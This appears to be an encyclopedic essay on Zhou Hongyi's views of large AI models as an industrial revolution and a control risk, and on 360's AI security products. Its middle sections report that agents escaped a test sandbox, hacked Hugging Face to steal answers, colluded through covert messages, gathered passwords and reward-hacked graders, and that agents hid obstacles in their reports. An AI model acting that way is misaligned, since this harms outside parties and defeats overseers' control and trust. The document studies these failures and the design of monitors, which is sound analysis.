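# Zhou Hongyi's view of large models as an industrial revolution and a control risk

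## Zhou Hongyi, 360 and the claim of a new industrial revolution

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎, born 1970) is a Chinese entrepreneur who chairs the internet security company 360, also known as Qihoo 360. Since early 2023 he has argued that large AI models start a new industrial revolution and that they may escape human control. In 1998 he started 3721, a search service for Chinese-language keywords. Yahoo bought it in 2004 for US$120 million, and Zhou then ran Yahoo's China business. He and Qi Xiangdong founded 360 in 2005, and the company built its business on antivirus software, a web browser and a phone app store. It also works for the state. In 钛媒体's October 2026 interview, *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, Zhou said that 360 had caught about 60 hacking groups with ties to foreign cyber forces.

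Zhou has served on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's main political advisory body. In 2024 he became the first chair of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. He comments on AI constantly, and in May 2023 he told 张 and 杨, in *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, that he seemed to have become a spokesman for GPT and an evangelist for AI. His company, 360, sells AI and security products to companies and government departments, the same customers he urges to buy them in his forecasts.

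Zhou often uses three terms. A large model (大模型) is a large neural network trained on vast amounts of data, usually a language model, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. A specialised model is a smaller one suited to a single industry, organisation or task. An agent is a large model with tools, so it can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Zhou compares the model to a brain and the agent to hands and feet.

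### Coal, power plants and a model for everyone

Zhou set out the economic claim on 25 March 2023 at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting hosted by a research centre of China's cabinet. According to China Banking News, he compared data to coal and large models to power plants. Companies and governments have piled up data for years and cannot use most of it. A model turns that data into something any industry can use, as a power plant turns coal into electricity. Two months later in Tianjin, according to China Daily's *360 Security Group founder*, Zhou said that large models turn previously unusable big data into insights that people can act on. As for distribution, he told the forum that every industry, company and individual would have a customised GPT, and by May he had added cities and government departments to the list.

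In the same speech he ranked GPT above the internet and the iPhone, and forecast that later versions would become conscious. His reason for the ranking was productivity. *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (Gao, 2023) reports him saying in July 2023 that large models directly raise the labour productivity of people and organisations. The internet and the smartphone brought information to people, who still had to do the thinking, whereas a model does part of the thinking too. *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) reports his argument that a dramatic rise in productivity would make a nation more competitive, so China had to catch up. He rejected a pause in development for the same reason.

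The power-plant analogy is imperfect. Electricity is the same for every customer, whichever coal produced it, but each hospital or steelworks runs differently. Knowledge of how it runs stays inside the organisation, so a model trained on the public internet lacks it. Zhou spent most of the next two years on this problem.

### Many small models instead of one large one

At a Beijing conference in July 2023 he listed four reasons why companies struggled to use public models. The models lacked depth in any one industry, and firms risked leaking internal know-how by letting a public model train on it. Nobody could guarantee that the output was true, and models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) cost too much to train and run. He proposed giving each organisation several smaller models, trained on its own data and run on its own machines.

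At Harvard in April 2024, Zhou said that computers set off a real industrial revolution only when they entered millions of homes and workplaces, so large models had to come "down from the altar" in the same way. 360 Tech Engineering's *Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi’s Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*, a summary from the company's own channel, also reports his claim that a specialised model could cut the cost from hundreds of millions of yuan to between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand. He advised entrepreneurs to train a model only after finding a task in which AI improves efficiency or experience tenfold, or cuts cost and labour tenfold. He thought too many founders built the model first and looked for a use afterwards.

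In *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024), Zhou said that China was among the leaders in large models but faced limits on chips and data. He described two routes. Companies could keep building bigger models, or they could take a general model of about ten billion parameters, or even a few billion, and train it further on data from one field, which would let them avoid competing for computing power. He named six areas of use: personal assistants, smart devices, traditional industry, emerging industries such as self-driving cars, scientific research and security. He had said at Harvard that China has the widest range of traditional industries to apply such models to.

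The cost and privacy arguments are sound as far as they go. The claim that a small specialised model can beat the best general one in its own field is much weaker, and the best evidence against it comes from Zhou. In June 2026 he said that the American company Anthropic had built its Mythos model mainly to understand and write code, but that the model turned out to find security flaws in bulk and write attacks that exploit them. 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* quotes his warning that large-model companies would ruthlessly finish off traditional security vendors. If a general coding model can threaten specialists in security, the field 360 knows best, other industries have reason to doubt that their own data will keep a small model ahead for long.

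### Agents as digital staff

From 2025, Zhou's emphasis moved from models to agents. He had already said in 2024 that a model is a capability and becomes a product only in a particular use. In 2025, 环球网 reported his view that agents fill this gap by linking the model's decisions to a company's processes. He now compares agents to employees. A good agent, like any new employee, uses only the tools the company has approved, while one that ignores rules and has unlimited permissions is a bad hire.

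His most useful business example shows why this new staff often fails to help. At 360's security conference in June 2026, Zhou described companies where everyone uses AI and programmers submit far more code than before, but the organisation gets no faster. These companies use AI at every step but keep the old sequence, which he called putting the most advanced engine on a horse carriage. The product manager writes a plan with AI, and it is discussed and approved at a meeting. Programmers then split the work into the part users see and the part that runs on the server, each group uses its own AI tools, and testing comes at the end.

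Suppose, for example, that a new feature takes 20 working days, five for writing code and fifteen for meetings, approvals, handovers and tests. AI that doubles the speed of writing code saves two and a half days, an eighth of the total. To save more, the company has to shorten the other fifteen days.

Zhou's own example was a software fault in a product built by four teams, each responsible for one part. Traditionally, the teams hold a joint meeting, and each starts by proving that the fault is not its own. In a company organised around AI, any engineer can give the entire code base to an AI system and have it search for the cause, and the product manager who took the customer's complaint can make the repair. Most of the saving comes from not holding the meeting. But this only works if management opens the code to everyone and lets people work outside their job descriptions. Zhou cited Anthropic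 as a firm that already works this way.

Agents also cost money to run. At first he encouraged staff to use tokens freely, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill use, to form the habit. Later his rule was that every hundred million tokens should produce something visible, such as code, a product plan or a reusable agent. He said that an agent following a fixed workflow has predictable costs, while one that is given only a goal and works out its own steps may use tens of times as many tokens, or over a hundred times as many. With OpenClaw, an open-ended agent that Chinese users call the "lobster", a weather query could take more than ten million tokens and a slide presentation more than a hundred million. By October he was advising companies to train all their staff first, then give them personal AI tools, and turn to workflow agents only after three to six months.

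### Jobs and the ownership of the gains

Zhou's view on employment has hardly changed since 2023. In his March 2023 speech, he expected no severe job losses soon, because AI could not yet replace human decision-making, emotion, imagination and creativity. He said the people at risk were those who did not use large models, and predicted that "AI trainer" would become a popular occupation. In June 2026, 杨 (2026) reported in *周鸿祎：AI不能完全取代人* that Zhou rejected the idea that companies could now lay off staff on a large scale. He said that agents do not go to work by themselves, and that people must judge their results, correct them and clean up after mistakes.

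This shows that some people will stay, but not how many. One person may be able to check the output of agents that do the work of ten, in which case the other nine jobs depend on whether demand for the product grows. Zhou's language has also shifted. In October 2026 he defined an "AI native" business as one where AI completes a full cycle of work without depending on people. A company that reached that goal would need far fewer of the correctors he had described in June.

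In September 2026, Zhou responded to a set of forecasts by Elon Musk. 凤凰网's *周鸿祎谈马斯克最疯狂的预言* (2026) reports that Musk, at a G20 meeting on 1 September, predicted that AI would add 20 to 30 percent to the world economy and would be able to do all purely digital work by the end of 2027. Within ten years, Musk expected more than a billion humanoid robots, each at least five times as productive as a person, and an economy that might grow more than tenfold. Zhou discussed a reply by Sun Liming, a professor who feared that the forecast would come true. Sun worried that output and share prices would climb while ordinary people felt poorer and lost the sense of worth that work gives them. Zhou agreed, and said the main question was who owns the most capable AI and how its gains are shared. If a few giants monopolise it, he said, everyone else will be a bystander.

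His answer is open source, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He concedes that it does not solve everything, but it does spread capability. A person with an agent can now do research, analysis and programming that used to take a professional team. This does not mean that income will spread too. Sun worried about capital flowing into chips, computing power, electricity and robots, and a free model does not change who owns them. Open source also suits 360. Zhou said in October that the company has chosen not to compete in building the large general models, and free ones lower its costs.

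### A common claim in China, and a test of it

Many others besides Zhou linked AI to an industrial revolution. Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, told a Beijing AI conference in June 2023 that ChatGPT had hastened an era of general AI that would lead a new industrial revolution, according to news coverage translated by the think tank CSIS in *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, called AI the technical engine of the fourth industrial revolution in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (张, 2024). Zhang foresaw large base models surrounded by industry models and small on-device models, an arrangement close to Zhou's. Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was more careful in 环球网's *中科院原院长白春礼* and said only that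 AI might set off such a revolution.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Wen Yi* (2023) presents the differing view of an economist who counts industrial revolutions by the kind of work machines take over. Machines first replaced labour in making consumer goods, then in making machines and materials, and since the rise of information technology they have been replacing brainwork. Wen considered ChatGPT a milestone in this third revolution, not the start of a fourth. Even a far better model would belong to the third under this scheme, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new industrial revolution.

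Productivity, or output per hour of work, provides a firmer test, and Zhou based his claim on it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, describe a general purpose technology as one that spreads widely, prompts further inventions and keeps improving, and so lifts productivity growth for many years. AI appears to them to have all three traits, but whether it will bring that growth remains to be seen. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that American productivity grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6 percent growth since. An industrial revolution should push growth above the earlier rate and keep it there.

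Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. So far the investment has added little to output. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and found that the buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the increase in GDP was about 0.6 percent.

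In Zhou's terms, Furman's simulation measured the construction of the power plants but not what factories do with the electricity. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In July Furman had told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point in total since 2019. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year over that period, or about 14 percent altogether. Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect and attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported a more optimistic view in February from a Stanford expert who saw the gains beginning. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 in July that growth had since slowed and that there was no AI miracle in the data.

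| Growth in output per hour | Years for it to double |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent a year, Furman's starting point | 47 |
| 2.5 percent a year, Furman's forecast with AI | 28 |
| 10 percent a year, the Silicon Valley hope that Furman rejects | 7 |

Furman's forecast would still be a very large change over a working life, and the weak figures so far do not rule it out. Electricity also took time to produce gains. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, recalled that factories had been built around one central engine and its belts, and that electric power allowed a different kind of factory only where owners were willing to redesign. Furman sees something similar now. Some firms have assigned many people to work out how to use AI and have no results yet, most have barely started, and perhaps a tenth have found large gains. Economists call this dip before a rise a J-curve,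 and Zhou describes the same thing with his image of an engine on a carriage.

People could use that explanation to excuse disappointing numbers for a long time. It would no longer be convincing if companies that had rebuilt their work around agents still showed no gain over those that had not. These figures are also American, while Zhou's forecast depends on the breadth of Chinese manufacturing, so a fair test of his forecast would need the same comparison among Chinese firms.

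## From machine consciousness to goal-driven loss of control

Zhou has warned about AI for as long as he has made his economic claim, and at first he tied the warnings to machine consciousness. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reports his forecast of 23 February 2023 that, within two to three years, ChatGPT would probably develop self-awareness that threatens the human race. On 30 March he predicted on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that "the GPT-6 to GPT-8 iterations will develop consciousness" and perhaps even evolve into a new species (Jiang, *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*). On the same day, Global Times quoted him as saying that it was too early to worry about the risks. That is hard to reconcile with his February forecast, which put the threat less than three years away.

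### From ability to consciousness

In 2023, Zhou argued that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would gain abilities its designers could not predict. He also saw ChatGPT as different in kind from earlier AI because it answered flexibly, while earlier systems, in his view, had only matched keywords to existing answers. By late March he was describing an "exponential leap" and an evolution that no individual could steer, but he did not say what would drive this evolution. Others at the time pointed to self-improvement, which Zhou had made part of his own argument by 2026.

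To infer consciousness from unexpected abilities, Zhou needed a further premise, that consciousness appears once a system is capable enough, and he offered no argument for it. An unexpected ability, such as writing working code, shows that the designers forecast badly, not that the model is aware of anything.

The deadline for the first forecast passed on 23 February 2026 with no accepted sign that ChatGPT had become self-aware. The second forecast is still open. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and, in November 2026, GPT-6.2, but no GPT-7 or GPT-8. Even when those models exist, the forecast may be impossible to settle, because researchers disagree about what would count as evidence.

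*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, thinks today's multimodal chatbots, which handle images or sound as well as text, are "already conscious". He argues that people can use a word correctly and still have a false theory of it. For example, most people wrongly assume that "horizontal" and "vertical" are equally common directions. If someone throws thousands of rods into the air, about 17 percent will be within ten degrees of horizontal and only 1.5 percent within ten degrees of vertical, because a rod can lie flat along any compass direction but stand upright in only one way. Hinton believes people are just as wrong about "experience", which they take for a thing, like a photograph, when it is a relationship between someone and an object.

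The rod example shows that a familiar word can mislead, but it gives no reason to think that chatbots have experiences. Hinton also said in Shanghai that robots learning from the world "will have experiences", which seems inconsistent with the claim that chatbots have them now.

Lin Zuoquan (2025), a professor at Peking University, argues the opposite in *人工意识*, holding that current AI is not conscious and will not be within ten years. He separates intelligence from consciousness, noting that babies learn and remember soon after birth but show clear signs of self-awareness, such as recognising themselves in a mirror, only at 18 to 24 months. He also uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer Chinese questions correctly without understanding the answers. Researchers can list properties that consciousness seems to need,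 such as attention, working memory and self-monitoring, but Lin points out that nobody knows of a set that would be sufficient.

This is a good reply to Zhou's 2023 position, but it doesn't support Lin's own ten-year forecast nearly as well. Lin reports that no theory of consciousness is generally accepted and that a large experiment published in 2025 failed to fully confirm either of two leading theories. Without knowing what produces consciousness, nobody can rule out conscious AI within ten years. Lin also says that an AI with fully human-level general intelligence would surely be conscious, which is close to the premise Zhou needed.

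Whether Zhou's first forecast came true depends on what "self-awareness" means. Lin mentions experiments in which language models accurately describe their own behaviour without clues in the prompt. If that counts as self-awareness, the forecast came partly true, though the ability threatens nobody. If the word means felt experience, there is no agreed way to check. In either case, awareness alone does not make a system dangerous. As the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt pointed out in 2023 in Scientific American's *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. Hunt expected the danger to come from systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow, and by 2026 Zhou was arguing much the same.

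### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking an internal test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to measure how much the models could do. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

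求是网's *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), an introduction to a programme with Zhou, describes two popular readings of the incident in China: that AI had awakened, and that OpenAI had deliberately left a door open and staged the affair for publicity. The timing counts against the second reading, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

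In 凤凰网科技's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026), Zhou called the OpenAI agent incident goal-driven loss of control, meaning that the agent had no malice but behaved in ways nobody could predict. He also called it a watershed and said that the security risks of agents were ten times as serious as those of models, a figure better read as emphasis than as measurement. In 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026), he explicitly denied that the AI had become self-aware. He thought loss of control was a real problem and more urgent than the science-fiction one of machine consciousness, and he expected more such incidents if developers kept loosening constraints while the technology sped up.

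A threatening incident had thus come about five months after his first deadline, and by his own account without the self-awareness he had predicted.

OpenAI's later investigation mostly supports his diagnosis. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attempts to cheat by looking up solutions were a primary driver of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have had no solution. Most already had the correct answer through cheating but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of further intrusion did not help them.

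One finding fits Zhou's term less well. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and then shared discoveries and divided the work. Some stopped pursuing their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. Others took on goals that fellow agents passed to them. Zhou defines goal-driven loss of control as harm done by an agent pursuing the goal it was given, but some of these agents ended up pursuing goals that no person had given them. Reading their instructions would not have revealed those goals.

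### How training can reward cheating

Zhou traces this behaviour to reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader often sees only the result, not how the model reached it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

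Suppose a model tries 100 very hard problems. Honest work solves 5 of them, while searching for stored answers solves 60. If each correct answer earns a point, searching earns twelve times as many points. A monitor that cancels the points for cheating would have to catch more than 55 of the 60 cases before honest work scored higher. If each caught case lost a point instead, catching 28 would be enough, though training would then also favour the kinds of cheating the monitor misses.

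OpenAI found this pattern in its own records. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files, looked for the code that graded them and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. The caution is justified because OpenAI did not train a second model without the reinforcement for comparison.

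Alignment, the training and other measures developers use to make a model act on human intentions and values, is supposed to prevent this. Speaking to 钛媒体 in October 2026, Zhou compared it to the political and moral education classes in Chinese schools and said that it fails once the drive to finish a task becomes strong enough. He gave the example of disaster films, in which well-dressed ladies and gentlemen are looting the supermarket within a week of losing water, power and supplies.

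Part of the incident matches this fairly closely. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". The model could state the limit and still exceeded it. But OpenAI had made these models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the filters it uses in public products. The incident is therefore strong evidence that weakened restraints can fail under pressure, but much weaker evidence about how a model would behave with all its restraints in place.

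### Four facts and three routes

Zhou made the argument most fully in the October interview. He began with four facts about what AI can now do, which bear on how much damage a failure could cause. He then described three ways AI goes wrong, which explain why failures happen.

He started from the move from models to agents. When a model fails, it produces false statements or invented data, which people can tolerate. But agents can press buttons, and through software connections to companies, governments, factories and cities they can already act on the physical world, so their mistakes do more harm.

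He then turned to hacking. Models such as Mythos now find security flaws faster and more cheaply than people do, and find some that people miss. Zhou called this a turning point because every attack begins with a flaw. His third fact is that hacking skill can be copied. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare and needs sleep, but anyone with an AI hacker that scores 80 can make a thousand copies at once.

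OpenAI said in July that its models had found and used new ways into real systems without seeing the source code, which supports the claim about flaws. A thousand copies of one model are not as effective as a thousand different hackers, because the copies share the same blind spots, but they can still divide the work and pool what they find, as the agents in July did. Zhou also said that people will be unable to withstand automated attacks. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, did detect and stop the July intrusion, but only after the attackers had reached some private data.

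The last of the four facts is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that follow them. Zhou conceded that nobody has a mature method yet, and relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their internal progress. He compared it to viruses, which people can't wipe out because they evolve around each new drug. The comparison is only partly accurate, because laboratories still choose which model to train next, whereas no one decides which virus survives. After the incident, for example, OpenAI locked away the main model and delayed other training runs. The comparison will become more accurate if laboratories hand those decisions to AI as well.

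Zhou was careful about what these facts prove. Together they give AI great destructive power, he said, which is not the same as harm.

The first of Zhou's three routes to harm is misuse by bad people, which he does not count as the AI's fault. The second is random error. Models calculate with probabilities, so the same system can give a good answer one day and a made-up one the next. He raised both problems in 2023, when he also warned that criminals could use ChatGPT to write phishing emails. He has since added the third route, in which an agent pursues its goal by any means, and he now considers it the most likely of the three.

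Zhou reasons that an agent without a goal is useless, so people always give it one. To reach that goal, it may have to do ten things, one of which may conflict with human interests even though the agent treats it as justified. He retold a story about an AI ordered to make ballpoint pens, which runs out of materials and comes to see people as rivals for what is left. He also suggested that if a state asked an AI to solve global warming, the AI might conclude that humans were one of the variables.

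Zhou no longer bases his argument on consciousness, but he still uses some of the language that went with it. He says that an AI with a goal has a will, and he calls today's models a "species", the word he used in 2023 for what GPT-6 to GPT-8 might become. He also cited a report that models under extreme verbal abuse seem to suffer and then break their constraints. His argument does not depend on these claims. In the example of the 100 problems, the model learns to cheat because cheating scores better, whether or not it wants anything.

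### Evidence that models game their tests

Zhou's own evidence comes from inside 360. He said that in a safety test, an agent that found answers in another folder on the disk would always go there first and copy them. He attributed this to something like the human preference for saving effort. 360 also tried OpenClaw, which it later decided not to build on. OpenClaw probed the firewall inside the company network and tried to manipulate databases, probably to complete some ordinary task. Zhou considers it more dangerous to keep in a company than a computer virus.

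Both accounts are plausible, but Zhou did not say how often the agents did these things, which models they ran on or whether anyone had told them not to. Taking answers from an open folder is hardly loss of control if the instructions allowed any method. The OpenAI investigation is much better evidence because it draws on records of both training and the incident, and because in some cases the agents wrote that they might be exceeding their task.

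Even so, it does not support Zhou's claim that every model today has a tendency to stop at nothing. OpenAI says that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website, and that agents only rarely found unauthorised ways to work together during training. The tendency also varies between models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two other tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Developers can evidently reduce one kind of misconduct, though another may increase. This counts against Zhou's view that such failures are philosophically unavoidable, because if their frequency depends on training, it is partly an engineering question.

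### The mouse and the tiger

Zhou told 钛媒体 that loss of control is certain and that only the size of the harm is in doubt. He compared it to a pet escaping, where the owner of a mouse loses only the mouse but the owner of a tiger is in danger. Asked, in effect, whether today's AI is the mouse or the tiger, he said that today's failures would probably not have very severe results.

The certainty comes mostly from the number of tasks. If an agent goes out of control in a fraction *p* of its tasks, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small *p* is. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on the share of failures that are severe. For illustration, the table uses rates of one failure in 10,000 tasks and one severe failure in 10,000 failures.

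| Tasks | Expected failures | Chance of at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 percent |
| 10 million | 1,000 | about 10 percent |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | over 99.9 percent |

In the first row, some failure is practically certain and a severe one is very unlikely. By the last row, both are practically certain, although the agent is no worse than before. Zhou's three routes support the claim that failures will happen, but they don't show how many will be severe. That depends on what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it. An agent that can only draft text is close to the mouse, but the same model would be much closer to the tiger if its owner chose to give it the passwords to a power station's controls.

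Zhou expects the share of severe failures to rise as agents gain skill and access. He said in October that many of today's stories about AI could become reality in two or three years if self-improvement proves really powerful. He gave ChatGPT the same time span in February 2023, but without that condition.

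## 360's models and its plan to govern AI with AI

Zhou proposes to address loss of control by having AI systems monitor, test and restrain other AI systems. 360 now sells such systems, but it entered the field with a chatbot. Yicai Global (2023) reported that Zhou showed a prototype on 29 March 2023 and called it a demonstration to satisfy the audience's curiosity. The prototype often gave wrong answers.

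### From Smart Brain to other companies' models

The finished model, 360 Smart Brain (智脑, or Zhinao), followed in June 2023. Li reported on the news site Jiemian that it had tens of billions of parameters and ten core abilities, and could produce pictures and video. 360 built it into all its products. Zhou took back his earlier statement that ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models. Ma (2023), in *360 upped ante in AI large language model*, described a digital double of Zhou with its own private knowledge base, which he said could reproduce his way of thinking.

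The model's size is uncertain. According to Gelonghui (2024), 360 told investors in January 2024 that Smart Brain 4.0 had 100 billion parameters. The model may have grown between versions, or a translator may have confused the Chinese terms for ten billion (百亿) and a hundred billion (千亿), which differ by one character.

The models that 360 released for anyone to download are much smaller and better documented. *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's model team trained a model of seven billion parameters from scratch on 3.4 trillion tokens. Most of the work went into the data, and cleaning alone removed 53.65 percent of the text collected from web pages. The team also found that deleting up to 30 percent of duplicate paragraphs steadily improved the model, while deleting 50 percent made it slightly worse, probably because the pages lost coherence. The resulting model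 was competitive with others of its size. 奇虎360's *360Zhinao3* (2025) announced an upgrade in April 2025, trained on a further 700 billion tokens. 360 ranked the upgraded model first on several tests among models with under ten billion parameters.

A month earlier, 360 researchers had taken a cheaper route. In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to reason at length through mathematics problems. They first trained it on about 76,000 problems with worked answers written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger Chinese model, and then on the 3,000 hardest. Next they used pairs of right and wrong answers to train it to prefer the right ones. Finally, they merged several versions of the model. The process cost about US$1,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition,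 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before training | 16.6 | 13.6 | 48.8 |
| After 76,000 problems | 69.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| After the 3,000 hardest | 73.0 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Finished Light-R1-32B | 76.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

DeepSeek's own model of the same size scored 72.6 and 54.9 on the two competitions, so this was a strong result for March 2025. But 52 of the 60 points gained on AIME 2024 came from the first stage, in which 360 trained the model on DeepSeek's answers. 360 had found a good way to improve other companies' models, which is not the same as building the best one.

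360 was already moving in this direction with its products. 钛媒体's *360宣布将智谱AI等15家大模型内置进360“AI助手* (2024) reported that 360 put models from 15 outside companies into its AI assistant in August 2024. SmartBrain API, 360's online service for businesses, lists a product that pairs 360's own model with DeepSeek-V3.

In 钛媒体's October 2026 interview, Zhou ruled out competing on general base models and said 360 would compete in agent platforms and AI security instead. He said the company did not have to be the most dazzling in the field, but it had to survive the wave. He also said that China's main shortage is computing power and that he expects open models to win, which suggests why he made this choice. 360 also has little money to compete on base models. DoNews puts its 2025 revenue at 8.69 billion yuan and its net profit at 263 million, about 3 percent of revenue.

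### From co-pilot to guard

In June 2023 Zhou told a conference in Qufu that, for safety, a model should be a "co-pilot" for companies and their staff, with human will playing the key part throughout the decision, 經濟通 reported. This rule is workable for a chatbot, because nothing happens until a person acts on its answer. It is much harder to apply to an agent, which people buy so that they don't have to take every step themselves.

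By March 2025 he had a new slogan, 以模制模, or restraining models with models, which Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) translated as "using AI to secure AI". 马, 樊 and colleagues (2025) give his reasons in *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*. A company's AI system has a base model, a knowledge base and agents. Zhou warned that models and agents make errors, and that the knowledge base can leak because a model that has read confidential files may describe them to anyone who asks. He said that traditional security products could not handle these problems, and proposed a specialised security model to cover all three parts.

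In 2026 the slogan became 以模治模, governing models with models. The two versions sound the same in Mandarin, but the new character means to govern, while the old one meant to restrain. Zhou presented the idea in Tianjin on 2 September. According to 中金在线's *网络空间安全论坛开幕* (2026), the plan has two lines of defence. One is meant to keep the model safe and its output reliable. The other covers an agent from its creation to its retirement and requires that people be able to audit it, intervene in its work and block it.

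新浪财经's *周鸿祎说AI来不及踩刹车，人类真能hold住AI吗？* (2026) describes the plan in more detail, though the site labels the article as AI-written from public information. In this account, a security model reads an agent's activity log and reasoning to try to predict when the agent is about to exceed its permissions. A person must approve important operations, and the system records them. The article compares this to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers assume that parts will fail and install cut-offs beforehand.

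Suppose a company's payment agent may read invoices and prepare payments but not change suppliers' bank details. A payment fails because an account number is out of date, and the agent tries to get into the supplier database. The security model detects the attempts in the log and holds the agent's next action until an employee decides whether to allow the change. If the employee refuses and the agent keeps trying, the company revokes the agent's passwords or closes its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. Zhou said in October that a company with thousands of agents needs a team of such security models that can observe the agents, halt them and close the sandbox at any time.

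Closing the sandbox stops an agent only if it is still inside, and OpenAI's models got out of theirs in July. An emergency stop therefore also has to cut network connections and cancel passwords the agent may have collected elsewhere, but this won't recover money the agent has already sent.

### Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen

Zhou unveiled two security systems at 360's conference in Beijing on 24 June 2026. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) searches software for flaws, and Yitianzhen (仪天阵) defends networks. Their names come from a famous martial arts novel about a sword and a sabre. Both systems are mainly meant to counter hackers, human or automated, but they are based on the same idea as the guards, that only AI can keep up with AI.

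According to 360's publicity text, published by 财经网, the difficulty of finding serious flaws protected defenders for thirty years, since only a few top experts and state teams could find them regularly. The text says AI has removed this protection, so Zhou wants China to find and repair its own flaws before anyone else can use them. Tulongfeng combines language models with the methods of security experts, databases of known flaws and automated tools. It has examined open-source code, operating systems, office software and agent platforms.

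Yitianzhen starts from the assumption that some attackers have already got in. Its agents work around the clock, sorting alerts, checking which are real and coordinating the response. Zhou compared the change to going from a crowd of human analysts to self-driving. 中金在线 reported results only for Tulongfeng. Without Yitianzhen's rates of missed attacks and false alarms, nobody outside 360 can tell how well it works.

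By the June launch, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, and Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Reuters could not independently verify the figures. In September Zhou said the totals were more than 10,000 found and 212 officially verified, or about 2 percent, and he repeated the first figure in October. If the later totals include the earlier ones, at most 1.6 percent of the flaws added over the summer had been confirmed by September.

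Few of the reported flaws have been confirmed, but the rest may still be real. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that it is not already known and judge how serious it is. A machine can produce reports much faster than people can do this, so a long queue is likely. The unconfirmed reports may also include duplicates, harmless bugs and plain mistakes. Tulongfeng's accuracy depends on how many reports the authorities have examined, and that number is missing. Tulongfeng is right about 95 percent of the time if they examined 110 reports and confirmed 105, but only about 3 percent of the time if they examined all 3,432.

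DoNews reported in March 2026 that OpenClaw's founder had confirmed a serious flaw that 360 found in the agent's software. This is good evidence that 360 can find real flaws, but it came three months before the launch and does not show how much of the work Tulongfeng can do without the experts.

### The comparison with Mythos

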